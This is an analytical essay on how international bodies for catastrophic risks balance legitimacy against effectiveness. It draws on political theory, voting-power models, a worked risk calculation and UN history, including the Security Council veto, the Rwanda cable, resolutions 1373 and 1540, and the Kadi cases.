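# Legitimacy and effectiveness in international bodies for catastrophic risks

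## What legitimacy and effectiveness mean, and how decision rules trade one for the other

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, for example from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). States try to prevent or contain such harm through international bodies. Several of these bodies date from the years after the Second World War, including the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others have only been proposed. They differ widely in who makes decisions and in what happens to a state that disagrees with a decision.

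Everyone bears these risks, but a few states control their sources. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the effects of a large nuclear war would spread beyond their borders. An engineered virus could escape from a single laboratory. States that don't control the source of a risk want a say in what happens, but those that do can usually carry on without consulting them. Time may also be short. If a disaster could happen in any month, states would remain exposed to it throughout ten years of negotiation.

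Governments can keep decisions in a body where each of them has a say, but such a body is often slow and sometimes deadlocked. If they instead give decisions to a small expert body with binding rulings, states that never agreed to a ruling may feel little need to follow it. How bad this trade-off is depends partly on what "legitimacy" and "effectiveness" mean.

### Who decides, and what "binding" means

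Member governments take the decisions in an intergovernmental body, whereas a supranational body's own organs can bind member states, including states that disagree. Governments create supranational power by delegation, the transfer of a defined power to a body that acts in its own name. They can delegate some powers and keep others, so the same organisation may be supranational in one respect and intergovernmental in another. For example, a government can let international inspectors into a plant but keep the decision whether to close it.

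A binding decision is one that states have a legal duty to carry out, whether or not anyone can force them to. Within a country, force normally backs legal duties because courts can call on the police. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that global institutions issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them, but do not try to monopolise the legitimate use of violence as governments do. A state that ignores a binding ruling has broken the law and may suffer in trade or reputation, but it may still be running the programme that the ruling was about.

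Effectiveness means how far a body reduces the risk it exists to reduce, not how many decisions it issues. The IAEA, for instance, uses declarations, accounting and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The number of inspections measures activity, but it is much harder to establish whether fewer states get the bomb because of them. Compliance figures can also mislead. Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues (2023) warn in *Global Governance* that high compliance may only reflect low ambition, since states can easily keep promises that require little of them.

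### Sources of legitimacy

People use "legitimacy" in two senses and switch between them. A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, judged by moral standards, and perceived legitimacy if governments and citizens believe it has that right. A body can have either kind without the other, because its reputation may not match how fair or honest it is.

Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution has the right to rule only if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and the people or states under those rules have reasons to comply that do not depend on liking each rule. Having good officials with good intentions is not enough. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason, even for a rule she thinks silly. These reasons matter for catastrophic risk because an international body changes a state's behaviour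 only if the state obeys rulings it would not have chosen for itself.

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to identify two sources of such a right. Input legitimacy (by the people) comes from the participation or representation of those affected. Output legitimacy (for the people) comes from solving problems well, particularly those that members cannot handle alone or by voluntary cooperation.

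Decision rules favour either legitimacy or effectiveness. Consensus means adoption without a vote because no member objects. It is strong on input legitimacy, since members who consented to a decision can hardly claim that it wronged them. It is weaker on output because, as Scharpf observes, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution when preferences conflict. Majority rule gets more done, but the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. Scharpf thinks participation alone can justify majority rule only where members share an identity strong enough for the minority to trust that the majority counts its welfare too. He doubted that the European Union had reached that point, and it would be hard to argue that the 193 member states of the UN have.

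Scharpf's two sources of legitimacy, participation and results, leave out the process between them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2013) used the term "throughput legitimacy" for the legitimacy that comes from a fair, open and accountable procedure. She argued that good results can make up for thin participation, and wide participation can make up for mediocre results. In her account, a good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent one undermines the legitimacy gained from both.

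If Schmidt is right, an expert body for catastrophic risks has a problem that a trade body does not. It has little input by design, so its legitimacy has to come from its output, which is the absence of disaster. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% a year. Twenty years without one are 82% likely if the body has no effect (0.99 to the power of 20) and 90% likely if it halves the risk, so nobody could tell from the record whether the body works. States will then judge it largely by its procedure, through which, on Schmidt's account, a body can lose trust more easily than gain it.

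### Dahl's dilemma, and a reply

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the conflict its best-known form in "A Democratic Dilemma: System Effectiveness versus Citizen Participation", a 1994 article in *Political Science Quarterly*. He returned to it in *On Democracy* (1998) with a deliberately absurd example. If each of a small town's 10,000 citizens spoke for ten minutes, the meeting would last more than 200 eight-hour days. So citizens must delegate, and they must delegate more as their numbers grow. Yet small units cannot deal with many of the problems that matter most to the people in them. Athens could not hold off Macedon, and city-states in general lost out to larger neighbours. Dahl saw no escape from having to choose between the greater participation that a smaller unit allows and the greater capacity to act of a larger one.

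The same calculation applies to governments. If each of 193 states speaks for ten minutes, a single round of opening remarks takes about 32 hours, or four full working days. Fifteen experts speaking for ten minutes each would take two and a half hours.

Governing a risk to the whole world takes the largest possible political unit, which is at the far end of Dahl's scale. Dahl doubted that international organisations could be democratic. He argued that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in old democracies, and would find it harder still to control an international organisation. Democratic control would require institutions that give citizens real influence, a public that follows the issues, competition for office across borders, and elected representatives able to control the international bureaucracy. It would also require a way to divide seats between countries of hugely different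 size. If each person has equal weight, large countries can always outvote small ones, and any arrangement that small countries would accept gives up that equality. And because some decisions fall hardest on particular countries, the losers would need a common identity with the winners, which takes generations to develop. Without all this, Dahl expected political and bureaucratic elites to bargain among themselves, and to call that democratic, he wrote, "would be to rob the term of all meaning".

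One reply to Dahl is that no actual country could meet his standard. Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, argues that international bodies should be compared with existing democracies, flaws included. In those democracies, citizens are busy and mostly inattentive, specialists approve medicines, and rights restrain future majorities that might tyrannise a minority. An international body that does about as well as the national arrangements it partly replaces deserves the benefit of the doubt. By that test he finds the European Union well within the normal range, given its limited mandate, its checks and balances, and the indirect control that national governments keep.

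The reply works well against the complaint that expert bodies are undemocratic simply because nobody elects the experts. It is weaker against objections to a body with binding powers over matters of survival. A parliament can rewrite the law governing its medicines regulator within a year, but it has to persuade the other parties to change a treaty body, or leave. Moravcsik himself cautions against extending his optimism about Europe to the rest of the world.

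### A standard between consent and world democracy

Buchanan and Keohane tried to find a test of normative legitimacy that global institutions could pass, and began by rejecting two simpler tests. The first is state consent, which holds that a body is legitimate if states created it by treaty. They object that many governments are themselves illegitimate and so cannot confer legitimacy. Requiring every state's consent would also let tyrannies veto everybody else's protection. Even a weak democracy's consent may mean little if staying out would ruin its trade. The second test is global democracy, which they reject because they largely agree with Dahl that there is no worldwide political community to vote in it.

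Buchanan and Keohane instead propose the Complex Standard, which combines several conditions. Democratic states should give the body their ongoing consent. The body should be minimally morally acceptable, meaning that it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It should offer a comparative benefit, one that no feasible alternative would provide much better. It should have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and declared goals. It should also produce the information outsiders need to check whether it meets these conditions and to debate its purpose. Buchanan and Keohane treat the conditions on rights, benefit and integrity as cumulative, so a body that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

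The comparative benefit standard treats effectiveness as part of legitimacy, not as the opposite end of a scale. By this standard, an assembly loses some of its right to rule when it is deadlocked, however many states sit in it.

Catastrophic risk poses two problems for Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy. First, outsiders cannot freely check a body whose files describe how to build a weapon or a pathogen. Buchanan and Keohane allow that other considerations can outweigh the presumption of openness, and perhaps outside reviewers with security clearance could check the body on the public's behalf, but that is much weaker than the scrutiny they had in mind. Second, the standard requires the consent of democracies, but some of the states that control the sources of catastrophic risk are not democracies. A body could have the right to rule and still fail because a government with warheads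 does not accept it. Its effectiveness can depend more on whether a few governments see it as legitimate than on whether it meets the moral standard.

### What a voting rule costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan (a different Buchanan) and Gordon Tullock gave a simple model of this trade-off. They asked how many members of a group should have to agree before a decision binds them all, and considered two kinds of cost. External costs are what a member can expect to suffer from decisions that others take against its wishes. These would be enormous if any one member could decide for the group, but they fall as the required share rises and reach zero under unanimity, since any member can then block what would hurt it. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required share, steeply near unanimity, because each of the last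 few members knows that the rest need its agreement and can hold out for concessions.

The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs (the harm to dissenters) and decision costs (the burden of bargaining). Let s be the share of members who must agree, and suppose, for illustration, that external costs are 100 × (1 − s) and decision costs are 10 ÷ (1 − s). The total is lowest at s = 1 − √(10/100), or about 68%. If decision costs double, the best share falls to about 55%. If external costs quadruple instead, it rises to about 84%. The model gives no special status to a bare majority, or to unanimity unless the harm to dissenters is very large.

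Lawyers have applied the idea to international organisations. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, summarises a 2014 article by Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who use the term "exploitation costs" for what Buchanan and Tullock called external costs. Posner and Sykes predict that groups of similar states will choose weaker voting rules than groups of dissimilar ones, because a state has less to fear from being outvoted by others that want much the same things.

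Catastrophic risk gives reasons both to lower and to raise the voting threshold in Buchanan and Tullock's model. A lower threshold reduces delay, which is dangerous when the hazard continues during negotiations. But a ruling on nuclear weapons or advanced AI may require a state to give up something it thinks its survival depends on, which favors a higher threshold. States can also refuse to join, an option that the citizens in the model mostly lack. According to Forethought, states readily join bodies that require unanimity but then find it hard to act through them, while majority voting makes it easy to act but hard to get states to join. Governments first gave up unanimity in the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where the scope was narrow and the delegates tended to be experts.

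Some rules fall in between. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. A double majority requires a majority in each of two groups of states, such as richer and poorer ones, so that neither group can impose decisions on the other. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, uses a similar rule. For many decisions, its Council needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each of several chambers.

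Consensus becomes much harder to reach as a body adds members. Suppose 193 states each agree to a proposal with probability 0.99, independently of one another. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14%. For consensus to have a 50% chance, each state would have to be 99.6% certain to agree. A veto is the power of a single member to block a decision that the others support, and under consensus every member has one. If only five states have a veto, as on the UN Security Council, all five agree 59% of the time even if each is much less likely to agree, with probability 0.9 (0.9 to the power of 5). The number of vetoes hinders agreement more than the number of seats does. With 193 voters who each support a proposal with a probability of only 0.75, a two-thirds majority still forms more than 99% of the time, while consensus essentially never does.

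These figures assume that states decide independently, but states vote in blocs and follow allies. This makes consensus much more likely. Ten solid blocs that each agree with probability 0.99 reach it about 90% of the time. Diplomats also rewrite a text until the objections stop, and a government that mildly dislikes the result may prefer silence to a fight. Bargaining can make consensus less likely, because a state that likes a proposal may still threaten to block it to win a concession elsewhere. Overall, consensus bodies agree far more often than the calculation implies, but they do so partly by weakening what they adopt. Multilateral talks typically settle on the lowest common denominator, according to Tallberg and colleagues, especially where agreement requires consensus.

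### Experts as a jury

The argument for a small expert body over a large assembly is that it can be both quick and right. The mathematics goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has a correct answer, each judge finds it with the same probability above one half, and the judges err independently, then a majority is more reliable than any single judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. With 15 such judges who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least eight are right is about 95%. This is the sum, for k from 8 to 15, of C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15−k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 15.

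The experts' mistakes cancel out only if they are different mistakes. Suppose that in one case out of five all 15 experts rely on the same faulty data and are all wrong, and that in the other cases each is right 87.5% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, and adding more experts trained on the same textbooks won't raise it above that. When each expert is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a majority is less reliable than a single expert. If each is right 40% of the time, which can happen when a whole field shares a wrong assumption, a majority of 15 is right about 21% of the time.

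The theorem does not imply that a body decides better because it is small. An assembly of 193 states, each judging independently and right 60% of the time, would reach the correct majority decision more than 99% of the time and outperform the expert panel. In practice, states vote in groups, and if they behave like five equal blocs, the figure falls to 68%. Experts offer better individual judgment and speed, but both advantages shrink if governments choose them for loyalty.

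Disagreement about values is a more basic limit, because Condorcet's argument applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a quantity of uranium has gone missing is such a question. How much growth a poor country should give up to lower everyone's risk by a tenth either has no correct answer or has one that experts are no better placed to find than anyone else, so a vote of 15 specialists on it reflects what those 15 people care about. Dahl suggested asking of any association whether some members are so clearly better qualified that the rest should entrust them with complete and final authority. Some members may well be that much better qualified to measure uranium, but it is hard to see who would be for deciding who bears the costs.

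### Three years or two months: a worked example

Suppose governments must weigh speed against consent in dealing with a hazard that has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe each month it continues. They can negotiate a universal treaty, which takes 36 months and then removes the hazard completely. Or they can let an expert body issue a binding ruling after two months. Most states comply with the ruling, but states responsible for a third of the hazard never accepted the body's authority, and they refuse.

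With the treaty, the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each month for 36 months. The cumulative chance over that time is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%, and it rises no further. With the fast body, which a good many states reject, the monthly risk is 1% for two months and a third of 1% every month after that. By month 36 the cumulative chance is 1 − 0.99^2 × (1 − 0.01/3)^34, or about 12.5%, less than half the chance with the treaty.

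The fast body's risk keeps growing, however. Measured in months at full hazard, exposure on the treaty path stops at 36. Exposure on the fast path is two months plus a third of a month for every later month. The two are equal when 2 + (t − 2)/3 = 36, which gives t = 104 months, or between eight and nine years. After that, the treaty path has the lower cumulative risk. If nothing changes, the chance of catastrophe under the fast body reaches 50% after about 17 years.

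The larger the share of the hazard that the refusing states control, the sooner the paths cross. If that share is r, they cross at about 2 + 34/r months.

| Share of hazard in refusing states | Risk by month 36 with the fast body | Month when the treaty overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 12.5% | 104 |
| One half | 17% | 70 |
| Two thirds | 22% | 53 |
| Nine tenths | 28% | 40 |

Refusal can also spread. States that complied at first may stop when they see others profiting from defiance, or the dangerous activity may move to where the ruling does not apply. If the uncontrolled share of the hazard doubles from a third to two thirds after the first year, the risk by month 36 is 19%, and the treaty overtakes the ruling at month 58. These figures depend on the share of the hazard and not the number of states, so the loss of one large state could change them far more than the loss of a hundred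 small ones.

This comparison favors the treaty because it assumes the treaty arrives on time and works perfectly. If bargaining weakens the treaty so that a tenth of the hazard remains, the crossing point moves from month 104 to about month 133. If the talks take 60 months, the risk on the treaty path reaches 45% before the treaty takes effect.

The example also assumes that three years of talks would win over the states that refused the quick ruling, but that depends on why they refused. *What if states don't listen?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes governments that do not understand a risk, lack the means to act, see too little benefit in acting, or simply will not act. Negotiation, money and a share in writing the rules can win over the first three kinds. A government of the last kind will not sign the treaty either, so waiting for universal consent adds 34 months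 of full exposure with no benefit.

Governments could also let the fast body act at month two while they continue negotiating the treaty. If the treaty still arrives at month 36, total risk is 12.5%. If resentment of the early ruling delays the treaty to month 60, total risk is about 19%, compared with 30% from waiting for the treaty alone. If refusal stays at a third, quick action does worse only if it delays the treaty beyond month 104 or prevents it altogether.

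## The United Nations: size, vetoes and internal hierarchy

The United Nations has an assembly in which every member state votes, and a small council whose decisions bind all members. The council consists of governments rather than experts, and any one of five governments can block its most important decisions. A large bureaucracy beneath both bodies decides what information reaches the governments.

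### Which organ can bind whom

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything, but on most subjects it can only recommend, so it can't order anyone to dismantle a missile or close a laboratory. Recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly does, however, set the UN's budget and each member's share of it, and a state two years behind with its payments loses its vote.

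The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so the UN is supranational in the sense that 15 governments can bind 178 others that had no vote.

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. It must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order sanctions, such as cutting off trade or communications, and if those are inadequate it can use force. The founders expected members to sign agreements to provide it with troops, but no state ever did. The Council instead authorises willing states to fight, and it relies on national governments to apply its binding sanctions.

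A Security Council decision needs nine votes out of 15, and unless the matter is procedural, it fails if a permanent member votes against it. Abstaining does not count as a veto, although the Charter calls for the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. Being absent does not count either, and the Council passed its Korean War resolutions in 1950 during a Soviet boycott. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

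Each voting requirement defeated a draft resolution on the same day in October 2026. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that Russia vetoed an American text on Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975. A Russian text then got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. The American draft would have closed the UN peacekeeping mission there in April 2027, and the Russian draft would have extended it to the end of October 2027. Since neither passed, the mandate ran out the next day, sooner than either side had proposed. Deadlock can therefore change the status quo, and any inspection or monitoring mission whose mandate has an expiry date faces the same risk.

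Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure such inequalities in 1954. Their index assumes that members join a coalition one by one in random order, and defines each member's power as the probability that it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. An elected member of the Security Council does this only by arriving ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. The chance is C(9, 3) × 8! × 6! ÷ 15!, or about 0.19%, where C(9, 3) is the number of ways to pick those three. By this measure, the ten elected members together hold less than 2% of the power and each permanent member holds nearly 20%.

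When the Security Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965, the elected members' combined share of voting power rose only from 1.3% to 1.9%. This measure somewhat exaggerates the permanent members' power, because it treats an abstention as a vote against, and permanent members often abstain and let others decide. Still, enlarging the Council would shift little power unless the veto also changed.

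### The argument over the veto in 1945

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, every Council and Assembly member had a veto. The UN reduced the number to five. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) recounts how Japan, after invading Manchuria in 1931, blocked a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League. The United States had never joined, and the League expelled the Soviet Union. The UN's planners wanted fewer vetoes, but they also wanted the strongest states to join and stay.

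The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China defended their voting formula in a joint statement to the San Francisco conference of 1945. They argued that they would carry the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and that nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed. They wanted the veto to cover investigations too, because an investigation might eventually lead to enforcement. They also pointed out that the elected members could block a decision if enough of them voted together, as seven of the ten can today by withholding their votes.

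The British government made the argument most plainly in *A Commentary on the Charter*, published the same year. It argued that the UN could not take enforcement action against a great power without starting a major war, and that if a great power turned aggressor, the organisation would already have failed, whatever its voting rules. Delegates signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test. The argument became stronger once both sides of the Cold War had nuclear weapons, because enforcement against a nuclear power could itself cause the catastrophe that the Council was meant to prevent.

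Truman later wrote that the US Senate would have rejected any arrangement without a veto. James finds that the leaders of all four sponsoring powers wanted the veto to apply in nearly all cases, and that they disagreed mainly about whether a state could use it in its own dispute. The number of vetoes was undecided until late. France nearly declined a permanent seat, and Roosevelt for a while wanted one for Brazil, but James thinks there would have been no UN with fewer than three vetoes.

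Smaller states objected that permanent privileges contradicted the equality of nations proclaimed in the same Charter. Their most persistent spokesman, the Australian delegate Herbert Evatt, accepted a great-power veto over military action, since the great powers would do the fighting, but wanted the veto limited to that. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said. He suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, or passing vetoed matters to a regional body. His side won one point in June, when an American envoy raised the Soviet demand for a veto even over discussion with Stalin in Moscow, and Stalin dropped it.

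The sponsors refused to concede more. Senator Thomas Connally, an American delegate, told the conference that it could defeat the veto if it also wanted to tear up the Charter, and he ripped a copy to pieces to make the point. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. The vote was a form of consent, but Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about states that cannot easily stay out of an institution apply to it. Within about a year, Connally himself argued against a veto when the subject was disarmament, asking how many criminals would ever go to prison if each could veto the judge. Another delegate repeated the remark in the United Nations' *Sixty-first Plenary Meeting*.

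The 1945 argument justifies a veto over the use of force against a great power. It is a much weaker case for a veto that protects a great power's ally, or one that stops the Council from finding out what happened. The sponsors' "chain of events" argument would justify these broader vetoes only if fact-finding usually led to war, and it rarely has. But the veto also covers Charter amendments, so the states that benefit from its breadth can prevent anyone from narrowing it.

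### Politics: drafts that never reach a vote

The Security Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to *In Hindsight* (2026), a review by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. It adopted 14 in the first half of 2026. Of those, 57% were unanimous, compared with 61% in 2025, 65% in 2024 and 84% in the decade from 2014 to 2023.

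These totals are low only by recent standards. During the Cold War, the Council averaged about 15 resolutions a year. A resolution does not necessarily make anyone safer, and some of the recent decline reflects missions that have closed and no longer need renewal. It is more worrying that in the first half of 2026 the Council did not vote on any draft resolution about Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

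A drop in Security Council vetoes can look like an improvement when states have only stopped trying, because sponsors who expect a veto often don't ask for a vote. Permanent members cast eight vetoes in 2024, the most since 1986, and four in 2025, according to *UN Security Council*, an analysis by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. The United Nations noted in its summary of 2025 that vetoes had reached their lowest level since 2021, but it also reported fewer decisions, meetings and defeated drafts.

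After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, for example, the fighting endangered shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution that encouraged states to protect merchant ships there, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it. Bahrain and the United States then wrote a narrower text about clearing mines. By early May it apparently had 138 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of UN members, but it never reached a vote because China and Russia objected and would probably have blocked it. In June, a resolution on attacks against peacekeepers, with more than 150 co-sponsors, passed unanimously (United Nations, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2823 (2026), Security Council Facilitates Stronger Accountability for Crimes*, 2026). It passed because no member with a veto objected, and the extra co-sponsors made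 no difference.

Political disputes also disrupt routine business. Council members choose the chairs of all their sanctions committees as one package. China and Russia do not recognise the committee on Iran, so in the first half of 2026 no committee had a chair, and the Council's rotating presidents carried out only the most urgent tasks.

The veto is a particularly serious limit on the Security Council's power over catastrophic risks, because the five permanent members own well over nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. The Council can bind every other state, but it can bind those five only when they agree. The best defence of the veto is that it has kept all five in the UN for eight decades, where they still meet and pass measures they all want. The League of Nations never managed to keep all its great powers.

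### Size: how consensus works among 193 states

The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but it has long adopted most of them by consensus, without a vote. Its recommendations are not binding, so their influence depends on which states support them. A resolution that the important states oppose has little influence, even with 150 votes.

A state that wants a General Assembly resolution usually circulates a draft and then holds informal meetings. Most governments speak through groups, such as the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries. Whoever runs the talks puts square brackets around disputed phrases and tries to get governments to trade concessions on them. When few brackets remain, the text goes out under a "silence procedure", under which it stands unless a government objects by a deadline. The Assembly's president then asks in open session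 whether members wish to adopt the text and, if no one objects, declares it adopted. Governments can afterwards state that they do not accept particular paragraphs.

Groups make this manageable, since a dozen spokespeople can negotiate where 193 could not. But each group has to agree internally first, and its spokesperson then has little freedom to change position without going back to the members. The process takes years on a hard subject, as it did with the World Health Organization's pandemic treaty.

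In the General Assembly, a single objecting state can force a vote but cannot block the majority, whereas in a body that requires consensus it can. This difference allowed the treaty banning nuclear test explosions to be adopted. Governments negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum of about 60 states that works by consensus, and India blocked it there in August 1996. Australia took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

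Majority voting allowed the test-ban treaty to be adopted, but it couldn't make India sign. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and 30 years later several still have not. It does seem to have helped establish a norm against testing. From its adoption until 2017, only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out confirmed nuclear tests. But the established nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop, so it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether got 122 votes at a UN conference, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

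Even the habit of consensus has weakened recently. In March 2026 the Assembly had to vote on whether to establish an International Coffee Day. The proposal passed by 150 to 1 with one abstention, according to a list kept by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026). That kind of vote takes only a few minutes, but a more serious loss came earlier in the same session, when delegates withdrew the Assembly's annual resolution on humanitarian aid because they disagreed about the UN's role. The Assembly had adopted it by consensus for three decades, according to the United Nations' *Omnibus Humanitarian Text Withdrawn after Decades of General Assembly Consensus*. A majority might well have passed the resolution, but part of its purpose was to show that everybody agreed.

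### Hierarchy: the warning from Rwanda

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN's peacekeepers in Rwanda, sent a cable to headquarters in New York. An informant who trained a militia had told Dallaire's officers that he had orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital, Kigali. The informant suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them, and he said his men could kill up to 1,000 in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would pull out of the peacekeeping force. Dallaire asked for protection for the informant and said he intended to raid an arms cache within 36 hours.

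The Secretary-General's military adviser received the cable and passed it to senior officials in the peacekeeping department, then headed by Kofi Annan. They replied that a raid exceeded the mission's mandate. They told Dallaire and the UN's civilian representative in Rwanda to take the information to President Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia, and to the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. Dallaire asked again in the following weeks, but headquarters would only let his troops help the Rwandan authorities recover weapons.

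The genocide began 12 weeks after the cable. Soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on its first day, and Belgium withdrew its contingent, much as the informant had predicted. About 800,000 people died in 100 days.

Annan, by then Secretary-General, appointed an independent inquiry under former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson. Its 1999 report found serious mistakes in how officials handled the cable. It said they should have given the cable the highest priority and taken it immediately to the Secretary-General of the time, and that the threats were grave enough to justify telling the whole Security Council. The inquiry found it incomprehensible that headquarters did not do more to follow up.

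Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore explain the UN's failure in Rwanda without assuming that anyone was callous. In a 1999 article, "The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations", and their 2004 book *Rules for the World*, they argue that bureaucracies get their authority from rules and expertise, and that the rules can come to matter more than their purpose. UN peacekeepers worked by consent, impartiality and minimal force, and staff at headquarters held to those principles more tightly because a more forceful mission had just gone badly wrong in Somalia. They saw Rwanda as a shaky ceasefire between two parties, a familiar kind of case with a standard response. Staying impartial made sense for a ceasefire, but it was disastrous when one side was preparing to murder civilians.

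Layers of officials are useful because most alarms are false. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 alarms, of which five are real, and each official passes on a real alarm 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. With one official, four real alarms and about 28 false ones reach the top. With four officials judging independently, only about two real alarms (0.8 to the power of 4 is 41%) and fewer than one false alarm get through. The longer chain is probably better for ordinary business. For a threat that could kill millions, losing three of five real warnings is far worse than checking 28 false ones.

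It is less clear how much a better reporting chain would have changed in Rwanda. France and the United States, two of the five states with a veto, had the warning within days. The ten elected members did not, and some later complained that the secretariat had kept them in the dark. Even when the killing was public knowledge in April, the Council cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. In May it authorised 5,500 troops, but ten weeks later only about 550 were there. The inquiry attributed the overall failure to a lack of resources and will, and a faster warning would not have supplied the soldiers that governments refused to send. Still, a direct line from Dallaire to the Council might have informed the elected members and made inaction more embarrassing, and a raid in January might have disrupted the preparations.

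### When the Council legislated for everyone

The Council can move quickly when its permanent members agree. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. Earlier sanctions had mostly targeted a particular state or group in a particular crisis, but this resolution had no named target or end date. It obliged every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and report to a new committee within 90 days.

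The General Assembly had already adopted a treaty on terrorist financing in 1999, but by September 2001 only four of the 22 countries needed for it to take effect had ratified it. The Security Council copied many of the treaty's obligations into a resolution that bound all states immediately, but left out its definition of the offence and its protections for the accused. Human rights groups objected that governments could now call their opponents terrorists and claim to be following UN orders. Lawyers questioned whether the Council had the power to do this. In *The Charter of the United Nations* (2003), Frowein and Krisch thought that quasi-legislative acts might exceed the police function that the Charter gives the Council.

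Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to secure and account for the materials used to make them. This time the sponsors negotiated for months, and the Council held an open debate in which dozens of states spoke. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that a body of 15 states, led by five nuclear powers, was not the right one to make non-proliferation law for everyone else. India warned that the Council was upsetting the balance between itself and the General Assembly. The sponsors added assurances that the resolution would not alter existing treaties, and Pakistan eventually voted for it.

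States were quicker to report under resolution 1373 than under resolution 1540, although resolution 1540 involved more consultation. Within about two years of resolution 1373, all 191 UN members of the time had sent at least one report on its implementation. Two years after resolution 1540, 129 had reported and 62 had not, although the deadline was six months. The comparison is imperfect because governments felt much more pressure to cooperate after September 2001, and accounting for laboratory materials is harder than passing a law on bank transfers. Many of the missing reports were due from small or poor countries with few officials to write them. By the end of 2022, 185 of 193 states had filed a first report under resolution 1540.

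Writing a report is also easier than guarding a laboratory. Many states passed new laws after both resolutions, but enforcement varies, and nobody knows how many attacks the laws prevented. Still, within weeks or months the Council imposed duties that a treaty would have spread slowly and unevenly. The duties were aimed mostly at terrorists and smugglers and hardly affected the permanent members' own arsenals, which helps explain why those members agreed.

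### The Kadi cases

The Council's sanctions against individuals met resistance from an unexpected source. From 1999 it kept a list of people and organisations it linked to the Taliban and later to al-Qaida. A committee of the Council's 15 member states decided in private who went on the list, often using undisclosed intelligence. Every state then had to freeze the assets of those named. The people on the list could not see the evidence or argue their case before a judge.

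In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. The European Union froze those assets by regulation, and he challenged the regulation in the EU's courts. A lower court dismissed his case in 2005, reasoning that states' duties under the UN Charter took priority and that it could therefore check the Security Council's orders only against the most fundamental norms of international law.

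The EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, reversed that decision in September 2008. It held that an EU regulation must respect EU fundamental rights even when it carries out a Security Council resolution, and that this one had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court did not claim to judge the Council itself. It accepted that authorities may freeze money without warning, because a warning would give the owner time to move it, but held that Kadi had to be told the reasons afterwards and have a chance to contest them. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

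The EU sent him a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list. The General Court struck down that measure too in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in 2013 because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations. In January 2010, the UK Supreme Court struck down British orders implementing UN asset freezes because Parliament had not clearly authorised such an intrusion on basic rights.

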